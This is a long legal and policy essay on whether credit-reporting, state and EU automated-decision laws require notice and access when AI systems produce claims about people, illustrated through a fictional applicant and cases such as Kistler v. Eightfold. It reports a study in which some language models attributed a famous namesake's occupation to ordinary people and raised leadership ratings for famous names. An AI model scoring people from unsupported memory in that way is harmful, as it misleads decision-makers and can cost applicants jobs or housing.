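| Missed payments | 10 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Card balances | 15 | 30 | 15 | 32 | 17 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 24 | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | None | 33 | 3 |
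| Total | 75 | 102 | | 128 | |

Laura's main problem is her card balances if the lender compares her with people who only just passed, but missed payments if it compares her with everyone. Only "missed payments" would tell her that something is wrong with the report. A lender that lists its top two reasons would mention both here. But the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a model with hundreds of inputs may have dozens of factors with similar shortfalls, so the list can easily omit the one that would have alerted the applicant.

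Machine-learning models make this harder because they do not assign a fixed number of points to each factor. The effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income, the age of their accounts and many other factors. Lenders can estimate each factor's contribution, for example by averaging how much the score changes when they add that factor to different combinations of the others, but the estimates depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison.

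In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, addressed credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises the circular as saying that lenders that use AI in any part of a credit decision still have to give the notices. A model's complexity was no excuse under the circular, so a lender that could not identify the specific reasons for a decision could not lawfully use the model.

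A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the sample form. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague. A third, in 2024, told employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply to background dossiers and algorithmic scores they bought from outside companies.

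None of these three circulars is still in force. The CFPB withdrew them on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists all three. The notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

The withdrawal left lenders' duties in place, because the circulars interpreted requirements that Congress and Regulation B had already created. A lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, whatever software it uses. The official commentary still requires it to disclose the actual reason for a refusal, even if the applicant may not see how that factor relates to creditworthiness. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations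 in court. But lenders can no longer treat the circulars as the CFPB's current view, and a lender with an opaque model has less reason to expect the CFPB to act against it.

### The newer laws on automated decisions

American states and the European Union have since written notice rules specifically for automated decisions. These rules cover more kinds of decisions than credit law does, and most apply whether or not a consumer reporting agency supplied the information.

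| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Content | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An automated output materially influences a decision on work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public services | General notice before use, then individual notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome | The decision, the system's role in it, how to ask for more and the person's rights | 1 January 2027 |
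| California privacy rules | A system substantially replaces human decision-making on credit, housing, education, work or health care | At or before collection of the personal data | How the system works and how to opt out or ask for access | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone | When the employer announces the decision | The reliance on the system, the human review, a contact and the right to a description of the data | 1 July 2027 |
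| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | A listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about people | No set deadline | The fact that the person is subject to the system | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |

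The Colorado entries come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes California's privacy rules, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes the notice under SB 947.

#### How much the decision-maker relied on the machine

These laws differ most in how heavily someone must rely on an automated system before the duty applies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers a decision that rests even partly on a report. Colorado requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. SB 947 applies only if the employer relied primarily on the system. California's privacy rules apply only if the business decides without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who understands the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and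 has the authority to change the decision.

Suppose a large employer with applicants in several places uses software to rank 500 candidates for a job, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. In Colorado, the employer would have to send each of the other 480 candidates a notice within 30 days, because their rank decided the outcome. In California, the employer would have to notify candidates before using the software, since no human reviewed most of them, but it would not have to write to the 480 afterwards unless they asked for information. SB 947 would not apply, because it covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. In the EU, the employer would have to tell all 500 that they were subject to the system, and a rejected candidate could ask for an explanation.

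If the recruiter instead skimmed all 500 applications with the ranking beside them, the company would have a better argument that California's privacy rules did not apply. A rejected candidate could not tell how carefully the recruiter had read the applications. Colorado's test is harder to avoid this way because a ranking can affect the outcome even when a person makes the final choice.

A notice given before an AI system is used can't reveal what the system claimed about someone or that the claim counted against them, because the system hasn't produced a claim yet. Colorado lets a company meet its duty to give advance notice with a prominent public notice, such as a link near an application form. People learn that an automated output contributed to a decision against them only from the later, individual notice.

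#### Summaries fall outside Colorado's rules

Colorado excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. It also excludes systems that summarise information without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Lawmakers presumably wanted to spare offices that use AI for routine paperwork. But if an American benefits office used a tool like the Home Office's and a summary omitted a crucial fact, the office could argue that it owed the applicant no notice.

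The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes some that help officials examine asylum applications. But the Act exempts certain systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A government could argue that this exemption covers a summariser. This leaves gaps where harm is hardest to trace and notice would be most useful.

#### What could still change

Colorado's law replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). That month, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law's start. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

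The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same day. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) published a draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Businesses would therefore have little time between the final rules and the start of the duty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind the office later.

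Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

California lawmakers weakened SB 947 before it became law on 30 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. One would have let workers sue for damages and get a copy of their own data from the last 12 months that the system had primarily used. It would also have covered "deactivation", the term gig companies use for shutting a worker out of an app. Under the final law, employees can get a description of the data but not a copy. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

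*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most of its high-risk rules. According to Steptoe, the amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Those sections include Article 26, which obliges deployers to inform people.

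Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and Steptoe notes that the amendment doesn't change dates it does not address. On a literal reading, people have therefore had this right since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to decisions that use a listed high-risk system, and the rules that define such systems are among those delayed, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 as the start of the rules for listed systems but does not discuss Article 86 separately. Until a court rules on the point, a rejected applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has its own rights concerning automated decisions.

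### Whether companies send the notices

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to notify candidates and publish the results of a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

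The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with no notice might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. California's privacy rules have a similar threshold, so compliance may be just as hard to check from outside. Colorado's lower threshold gives companies less room to decide that they are exempt, but they still make the initial judgement.

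Regulators have not closed this gap in New York. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations of a notice law, because the people the law protects do not know what they should have received.

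These notices are probably more reliable in lending than they will be in hiring. Lenders have sent credit notices for decades, examiners inspect banks, and refused borrowers expect a letter. Employers using new software have none of this experience, and rejected job applicants are used to hearing nothing. Compliance in lending is therefore a poor guide to compliance with Colorado's duties once they start.

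### What people do with a notice

The most useful figures on how people respond date from 1992, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen followed 15,703 people whom lenders had refused credit. The firm did the study for the credit bureaus' trade association, and the US Government Accountability Office described it to Congress in 2003.

| Step | People | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A lender refused them credit | 15,703 | 100% |
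| They asked for their credit report | 1,223 | 7.8% |
| They disputed something in it | 304 | 1.9% |
| The lender reversed the refusal | 36 | 0.2% |

Only about one person in thirteen asked for the report. Many of the rest may have known why the lender turned them down, or tried another lender, so the low number of requests does not prove that the notices failed. But some probably had errors in their reports that they never found.

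Among the people who looked at their reports, 36 out of 1,223, or about 3%, got the refusal reversed. If the same share of everyone else could have done so, about 460 of the 15,703 refusals were reversible, and people got 36 of them reversed. The real number of missed reversals is probably lower than this implies, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to look. But reversals are a narrow measure of success, since someone might correct an error too late to get the loan they wanted but benefit the next time they apply.

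The study has other limits. The credit industry paid for it. Also, people in 1992 had to write or telephone for a report they can now get online in minutes, so the response may be higher today. Even so, the figures show that delivering a notice to nearly everyone does not mean that all but a few will investigate.

The notices also benefit people who don't act on them. A lender that has to give its reasons must record them, and an employer that has to send a copy of a report knows that the applicant may challenge it. This may make both more careful. The 1992 figures could not measure this effect because they counted only refusals that had already happened.

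### Generic reasons

One likely explanation for the low response is that the letters tell people too little. A reason such as "insufficient credit references" fits thousands of applicants and gives none of them anything to check. If notices are this vague, a company can comply fully with the law and still tell the affected person almost nothing.

Courts have sometimes agreed that such reasons are inadequate. General Motors' finance company refused a man named Fischl a car lease, and its letter gave the reason as insufficient credit references. In 1983 a federal appeals court found this too vague to meet the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also faulted the company for failing to disclose that it had used a credit report. But Regulation B's official commentary still allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

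Colorado's draft rules would require more. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes an August version under which companies would have to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and a reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, concludes that Colorado employers will not be able to use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. In effect, the draft would apply to jobs and housing the position on opaque models that the CFPB once took on credit and has since withdrawn.

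Colorado makes compliance easier for lenders by letting them use their federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements. The American Financial Services Association (2026), a lenders' trade group, welcomed the August draft for specifying what such a notice must contain.

Even with better reasons, a person may not be able to contest a decision. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the Colorado rules, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that a person needs to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. A list of data categories is not enough for this. If Laura learned only that an employer's software had used "criminal records" and "employment history", she would not know that the criminal record belonged to someone else.

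A generic notice can still be useful if the person can easily get the report used in the decision, because the notice then only has to prompt them to look. Laura's letter about the car loan did not mention the other woman's credit card, but it told her that a report had counted against her and named the company that held it, and she found the card by reading the report. The free copy therefore matters as much as the reasons, and the employment rules protect people better than the credit rules do because applicants receive the report automatically.

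This defence is weaker for the newer laws. Colorado's notice must explain how to request the system's name and the types and sources of personal data it used, but the statute does not expressly require the company to disclose the output. A person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The company may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. California's privacy rules are stronger on this point, because a person who asks for access can obtain the specific output and learn how the business used it.

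The defence fails if nobody kept a record of the claim. A credit agency can produce Laura's report months later, but an employer who asked a chatbot about her may have closed the window without saving the answer, leaving nothing for her to request. A useful notice about generated text would have to include the claim itself, as the employment rules already require for background reports, and the decision-maker would have to save a copy before acting on it.

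## Whether these duties reach generative systems

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject Laura Kemp because a background report lists a namesake's conviction must first send her a copy of the report. This duty exists only if the information came in a consumer report, and only a consumer reporting agency can issue one. If the employer learned of the conviction from a chatbot instead, Laura might never hear about it. Her right to notice in that case depends on whether a company that sells or runs an AI system can be a consumer reporting agency.

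### The definitions, element by element

The Act defines an agency as anyone who, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply consumer reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication by such an agency that bears on a person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics, mode of living, or credit worthiness, standing or capacity. It must also serve, or be expected to serve, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act authorises, such as a tenancy. A "consumer" is an individual, so Wolf River Electric would have no rights under the Act.

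| Element | Hiring vendor's score | Chatbot's answer about a named person |
|---|---|---|
| Communication of information about an individual | Yes | Yes |
| Fee or cooperative nonprofit basis | Yes | Yes for paid plans, arguable for free ones |
| Regularly assembling or evaluating | Disputed | Plausible when it searches the web, doubtful when it relies on memory |
| Purpose of supplying consumer reports to third parties | Disputed | Probably not |
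| Bearing on character, reputation and so on | Probably | Often |
| Use in a listed decision | Yes | Only for some users |

A chatbot that searches the web for Laura's name and condenses the results seems to be "assembling" information about her. In 2011, Federal Trade Commission staff treated Social Intelligence, a company that compiled reports on job applicants from social media, as a consumer reporting agency. "Assembling" fits less well when a model answers from its training alone, because nobody gathered information about Laura in particular and the provider has no file on her. But the CFPB's 2024 circular, since withdrawn, suggested that collecting people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers could count as assembling.

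A provider can also argue that its customer does the assembling. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), a couple had trouble refinancing their home because Fannie Mae's underwriting software wrongly treated an earlier short sale as a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because it had licensed a tool, and the lenders who used it did the assembling and evaluating. But the software worked largely on credit reports the lenders had ordered themselves, so the ruling is less helpful to a vendor that adds its own data.

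The purpose element is the hardest for a general chatbot to meet. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a state agency in Georgia rejected a job applicant after a Thomson Reuters database wrongly attributed a theft conviction to her. The company had barred customers from using the database for hiring and had taken steps to enforce the ban. Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports, so Thomson Reuters was not one.

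The same case limits the phrase "used or expected to be used", which might otherwise cover any answer an employer relied on. The Georgia agency used the database in a hiring decision, but that alone could not make Thomson Reuters a consumer reporting agency. The Act's list of decisions also has gaps. It defines employment purposes in terms of hiring or keeping someone "as an employee", so the definition may not cover a promoter choosing a fiddler for one concert.

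### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a proposed class action in a California state court against Eightfold AI, whose hiring software PayPal uses. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. On 17 December 2025 she had applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through a link whose address included "eightfold.ai/careers", but she got no interview.

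Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, allege that Eightfold gives employers a "Match Score" for each applicant, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. They describe how it works mainly from an Eightfold engineer's blog post:

1. A language model compares the applicant's profile with the job description by meaning, so it can treat a machine learning engineer at a fintech company as similar to a data scientist at an insurer.
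2. The software calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, and their similarity to the hiring manager and to people who have done the job well.
3. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a prediction of success.

Employers see a ranked list of applicants and, according to the lawsuit, typically review only those near the top. The software also labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to the law firm Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold describes the score as a match between a candidate and a particular job, not a stand-alone rating of the candidate. Predicting who will succeed in a job usually involves judging their personal characteristics, although Eightfold's description might support an argument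 that the score does not bear on anyone's character.

If the score is a consumer report, Eightfold should have made employers certify that they had told applicants about it and got their permission, and PayPal should have sent Kistler a copy before rejecting her. She and Bhaumik say that none of this happened. As the National Law Review points out, they don't have to prove that the score was biased, because their claim is about missing procedures.

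The two sides disagree about where the data came from. Kistler and Bhaumik cite Eightfold's privacy policy as evidence that the company adds information from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow to what applicants submit. They also allege "upon information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge, that Eightfold gathered Kistler's social media profiles, location data and browsing activity. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, Eightfold says that it does not scrape social media and that it relies on data that candidates share intentionally or its customers provide.

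Eightfold moved the case to federal court in San Francisco on 2 March, according to the certification company AI CERTs. In April it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the Act does not cover such software, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July the company added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). It accepted that the Act applies to reporting agencies whatever technology they use.

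At this stage a judge has to assume that plausible factual allegations are true, so Eightfold can't win just by denying that it uses outside data. It has a better chance with the argument from *Zabriskie* that employers do the evaluating and Eightfold only supplies the tool. The law firm ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that courts could see the score as much like an employer's internal scoring if most of the data comes from the employer or the system is built into the employer's decision-making. But it also notes that predictive reports about job applicants have sometimes counted as consumer reports.

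Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open on 1 October, and the court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December. A ruling against Eightfold would let the case continue without establishing that the company is a reporting agency. The effect of a ruling in its favour would depend on the judge's reasoning. If the judge decided that software companies like Eightfold only supply tools, the Act would not cover most hiring vendors. If the judge decided only that the allegations about outside data were insufficient, other applicants could bring similar claims with better evidence.

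The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which for a million applicants would total $100 million to $1 billion. But the Supreme Court held in *Safeco* that a company does not violate the Act wilfully if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear provision, even a mistaken one. Eightfold could therefore be a reporting agency and still owe applicants only the losses they can prove.

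### Four hard cases

#### A vendor's model scores an applicant

Suppose a vendor's model gives Laura 2 out of 5 for the warehouse job, and nobody opens her application. If the score is a consumer report, the employer must give her a copy before rejecting her and an adverse action notice afterward. If not, her rights depend on where the job is. From January 2027, an employer in Colorado would have to notify her within 30 days. In New York City, Mills notes, employers must notify candidates ten business days before using certain hiring tools, so the notice comes too early to include a score. In many other states, the employer would not have to tell her anything.

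A stored score is easier to prove than a conversation, but Laura may have trouble getting it. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday, another hiring software company. To belong to the group, each must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that it did, and notes that each employer chooses which features to switch on.

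*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers. Laura would have to seek her records from the employer that rejected her. The web address Kistler saw is useful evidence that Eightfold's software handled her application, but it doesn't show that anyone relied on a score.

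#### A recruiter privately asks a chatbot

Suppose a recruiter types Laura's name into a general chatbot, reads that she has a conviction for theft and moves on to the next candidate. The chatbot's provider is probably not a reporting agency, so the employer owes Laura no notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the recruiter instead pastes in a background report and asks for an opinion, the employer owes her notice because of the report, whether a person or a model evaluated it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* makes the same point about hiring decisions generally.

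Colorado's law might apply, because the answer influenced a decision about work. If the recruiter asked only for a summary of public information, the employer could try to rely on the exclusion for summaries. That would be harder if the recruiter had asked whether to hire her, because the answer would be a recommendation. In the EU, when an employer collects personal data about a candidate from a source other than the candidate, Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires the employer to tell the candidate within a month.

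All these rules depend on the employer knowing about the conversation. A recruiter who used a personal account may have told nobody. A court could order someone to produce the chat history and the provider's logs, which could prove what the recruiter read, but Laura would first need a reason to sue.

#### A landlord reads an AI search summary

A landlord who rejects Laura because of a claim in a tenant-screening report owes her an adverse action notice. If the landlord instead read the claim in an AI Overview after searching her name, they almost certainly wouldn't owe her one. Google shows these summaries to anyone who searches, for any reason, so it would be hard to argue that it produces them to supply consumer reports.

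In Colorado, the landlord could argue that the Overview only summarised information for a human reader. Laura might respond that the Overview made an inference when it wrongly connected her to another woman's conviction. A court could accept this, but the landlord would not send her anything without first recognising that the law applied.

Laura might find the false claim by searching her own name. But to prove that the landlord had read it, she would need the landlord's browsing history and Google's record of the text it displayed, if Google still had one.

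#### A model fills in what the file leaves out

A hiring model can also use a claim that appears nowhere in the application. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) gave three models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. The models were asked for each person's occupation, age group and country, and told to use only the text. When the text contradicted the public figure's real details, the models always followed the text. When the text omitted the detail, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they could not tell, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation in 17% of cases. For example, it classified a person named Sheryl Crow as an entertainer from a text that said only that she liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden.

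Wang and Song then asked the models to rate applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous name raised Gemini's average rating from 1.08 to about 1.36. GPT's rose by 0.22 points, but the increase was not statistically significant in the sample held back for confirmation. Claude's rating did not change.

The study tested only famous names, and GPT filled in occupations much less often for people who had been in the news for a single month. The effect is probably even smaller for private people. However, GPT and Gemini identified about 15% and 20% of the invented names, respectively, as belonging to specific people, so an obscure name may not prevent a model from associating an applicant with someone else.

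The employer would owe Laura the same notice as for any other score. But neither a copy of the score nor a list of data sources would necessarily reveal that the model had used its memory. The employer might sincerely believe the model had used only her application.

To test this, someone could score the application many times with Laura's name and many times with the name masked. A difference in the scores would show that the name mattered, although the model might have been responding to the gender or ethnicity the name suggested. Laura can't run the test without the employer's system and instructions. The employer could run it, or could mask names before scoring, which eliminated the effect in Wang and Song's experiment.

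### Should AI providers count as reporting agencies?

The main argument for extending the Act is that Laura suffers the same harm wherever the landlord gets the false report of a conviction. Automation was already part of the problem the Act was meant to solve. Kistler and Bhaumik quote a 1970 speech in Congress that warned of people's lives being reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine".

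Providers can also often tell what an answer is for. Reporting agencies have to establish why a customer wants a report, whereas a chatbot's users may say why they are asking without being prompted. If someone asks whether to rent a flat to Laura Kemp, the provider's system has a clear sign that a housing decision will follow. It seems odd for the law to treat that use as unexpected because the provider also answers questions on unrelated subjects.

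Under current law, however, a company's overall purpose matters more than what one user types, and providers can point to their terms. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, barred users from using output about a person for important decisions, such as credit, employment or housing decisions. *Kidd* suggests that such a ban can protect a company that enforces it, but a disclaimer alone may not be enough. Spokeo, a website that sold profiles of people, told users in 2010 not to use the profiles for hiring or similar decisions. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Spokeo had marketed them to recruiters and done too little to stop existing customers from using them that way. Spokeo settled in 2012 for $800,000.

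A provider that bans screening in its terms but readily answers screening questions is in a weaker position than Thomson Reuters was. A ban that protects the provider still does not help Laura if the recruiter ignores it.

#### Speech

Extending the Act to every statement a model makes about a person would probably prompt a First Amendment challenge. When xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, it argued that requiring AI systems to avoid differential treatment of protected groups compels speech. A judge paused the case in April 2026 at the joint request of xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Colorado replaced the law the next month, before the court ruled on that argument.

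Credit reports have weaker constitutional protection than most speech. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court's lead opinion treated a false credit report sent to five subscribers as a matter of purely private concern. A chatbot's answer to a recruiter about a job applicant looks similar. A notification law limited to screening people for jobs and similar decisions would therefore be much easier to defend than one that also covered matters of public concern, such as a voter's question about a senator's record.

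#### The burden on a general tool

Reporting agencies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". In 2022 a coding error at Equifax, one of the largest agencies, altered some people's credit scores for about three weeks. Equifax argued that it could reasonably read the accuracy duty as not applying to scores, but a judge let the claim proceed, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement in August 2026.

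Equifax could correct its code, but no equivalent fix exists for all of a language model's errors about people. Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests these errors are most likely for people the web rarely mentions. A provider with this duty might refuse to discuss private individuals at all. That would protect Laura from the recruiter's chatbot but would also stop her from asking about a prospective landlord.

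The Act's other duties fit even less well. An agency may release a report only for a purpose that the Act authorises. If a provider counted as an agency for everything it generated about people, it could not answer a question about someone asked out of curiosity. It would also have to show people their files and investigate disputes. To do this for generated answers, it might have to start keeping records on millions of people, which would create a new privacy problem.

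#### A narrower duty

Congress could avoid most of these problems by covering AI products sold for screening but not general chatbots. For information from chatbots and search engines, it could put the duty on the decision-maker. The Act already gives refused borrowers a right to ask about information that a lender obtained from someone other than a reporting agency. Congress could extend this rule to employers and landlords and require them to send the claim itself. That would cover both the recruiter and the landlord, provided that they admitted what they had read. Federal regulators seem unlikely to act first. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed treating many more data brokers as reporting agencies, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

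## Rights to see what is held about you

People receive an adverse action notice only after someone has refused them something. An access right lets them see what an organisation holds about them at any time, without giving a reason. Americans have had some form of this right over their credit files since 1970. European data protection law gives people a similar right against almost every organisation that handles information about them. Legislators wrote both rights with stored records in mind, so it is unclear how much people can learn from either about claims that a model generates on request.

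### How access to a credit file works

If Laura asks a consumer reporting agency for her file and proves who she is, the agency must show her everything in it and the sources of most of the information. The three nationwide credit agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, must each give her one free report every 12 months through a shared website. In 2023 they made free weekly online reports permanent. Companies that keep nationwide files for narrower purposes, such as tenant screening, must also give her a free report each year, but she has to know which ones to ask.

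The file includes a record of inquiries, which lists everyone who obtained a report on Laura in the past year, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. She can therefore see that a landlord looked her up even if the landlord never told her.

Suppose Laura disputes the entry for the other woman's credit card on 1 July. The agency must pass the dispute to the card company within five business days, investigate free of charge and finish by 31 July, 30 days after it received the dispute. If she sends more evidence before then, the agency can take up to 15 days longer. If she found the error through her free annual report, the agency has 45 days instead of 30. It must delete or correct the entry if it is wrong or nobody can verify it, and must send her the result within five business days of finishing.

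If the agency deletes information from Laura's file, she can also ask it to tell people who already received her report. The agency must notify anyone she names who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they got it for employment purposes. Her file lists these recipients, so she knows whom to name.

The investigation can be superficial. The CFPB reported in 2012 that the nationwide agencies passed about 85% of disputed items to the companies that had supplied them and resolved the rest themselves. This works badly for a mix-up like Laura's. The card company may truthfully confirm that a Laura Kemp owes it money, because the mistake is in the agency's matching, not the company's records.

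### How many files are wrong, and how many people look

Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to measure how accurate credit reports are, and the main results are in a report dated December 2012. Researchers recruited 1,001 people from a random sample of Americans with credit files. They went through each participant's reports with them, 2,968 in all, and encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit score. FICO, the company behind the most widely used score, then recalculated the scores of participants whose reports had changed.

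| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,001 | 100% |
| Found a possible error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan | 52 | 5% |

Not every change proves an error, because an agency must also delete accurate entries that nobody can verify. Agencies may also have left some real errors in place. For a follow-up report in 2015, the Commission went back to 121 participants with unresolved disputes. It found that 84 still believed at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of those planned to drop their disputes.

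A newer survey found more errors but is weaker evidence. In 2024 the advocacy groups Consumer Reports and WorkMoney had more than 4,000 volunteers check their own credit reports. About 44% found at least one error, and 27% found one serious enough to affect their finances. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody confirmed the errors, so the higher figures don't show that reports have become less accurate.

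Most people do not look at their credit reports. The CFPB estimated in 2012 that about 44 million people a year, roughly one in five of those with files, obtained their reports from the nationwide agencies. If a dispute would change the reports of 21% of more than 200 million people, that is over 40 million people, yet the agencies received only about 8 million disputes from consumers in 2011. Many of the undisputed errors were probably harmless, but the 5% of people whose errors could raise the cost of a loan would still number about 10 million. More people probably look now that weekly reports are free and phone apps display credit files.

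### The European rights

The GDPR applies in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. It puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller can be a credit agency, an employer or an AI provider.

#### Notice of data from elsewhere

Article 14 is the closest European law comes to a general duty of notice. A controller that obtains someone's data from another source must tell that person, normally within a month, what kinds of data it has, where they came from and what it will do with them. If it intends to pass the data to someone else, it must give notice by the time it first does so.

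This duty might cover generated claims. In a 2024 case about Hungarian Covid certificates, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 14 as covering data that a controller produces itself as well as data it gets from others. On that reading, if a chatbot told a user that Laura had a conviction for theft, the provider would have to notify her by the time the user saw the answer. No regulator seems to have asked a provider to do this.

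A provider would almost certainly rely on the exception in Article 14, which does not require individual notice if giving it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidance on how the exception applies to training data. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026).

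Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a developer should weigh the effort of telling people it has collected their data against how not knowing would affect them. The factors include the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. In one example, a developer that collects up to 20 years of social media and forum posts with no direct identifiers may publish a general notice on its website instead of contacting anyone. In another, a developer that collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their full names and email addresses, has to write to each of them.

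The guidelines warn commercial developers not to rely on the exception routinely, but they also tell developers to do the weighing for the dataset as a whole rather than for each piece of data. This makes individual notice unlikely for someone like Laura. She could lose a job over one false sentence about a theft conviction, but that sentence hardly counts in a dataset of billions. The draft guidelines concern the collection of training data, so they do not settle what a provider owes someone when its model generates a claim about them.

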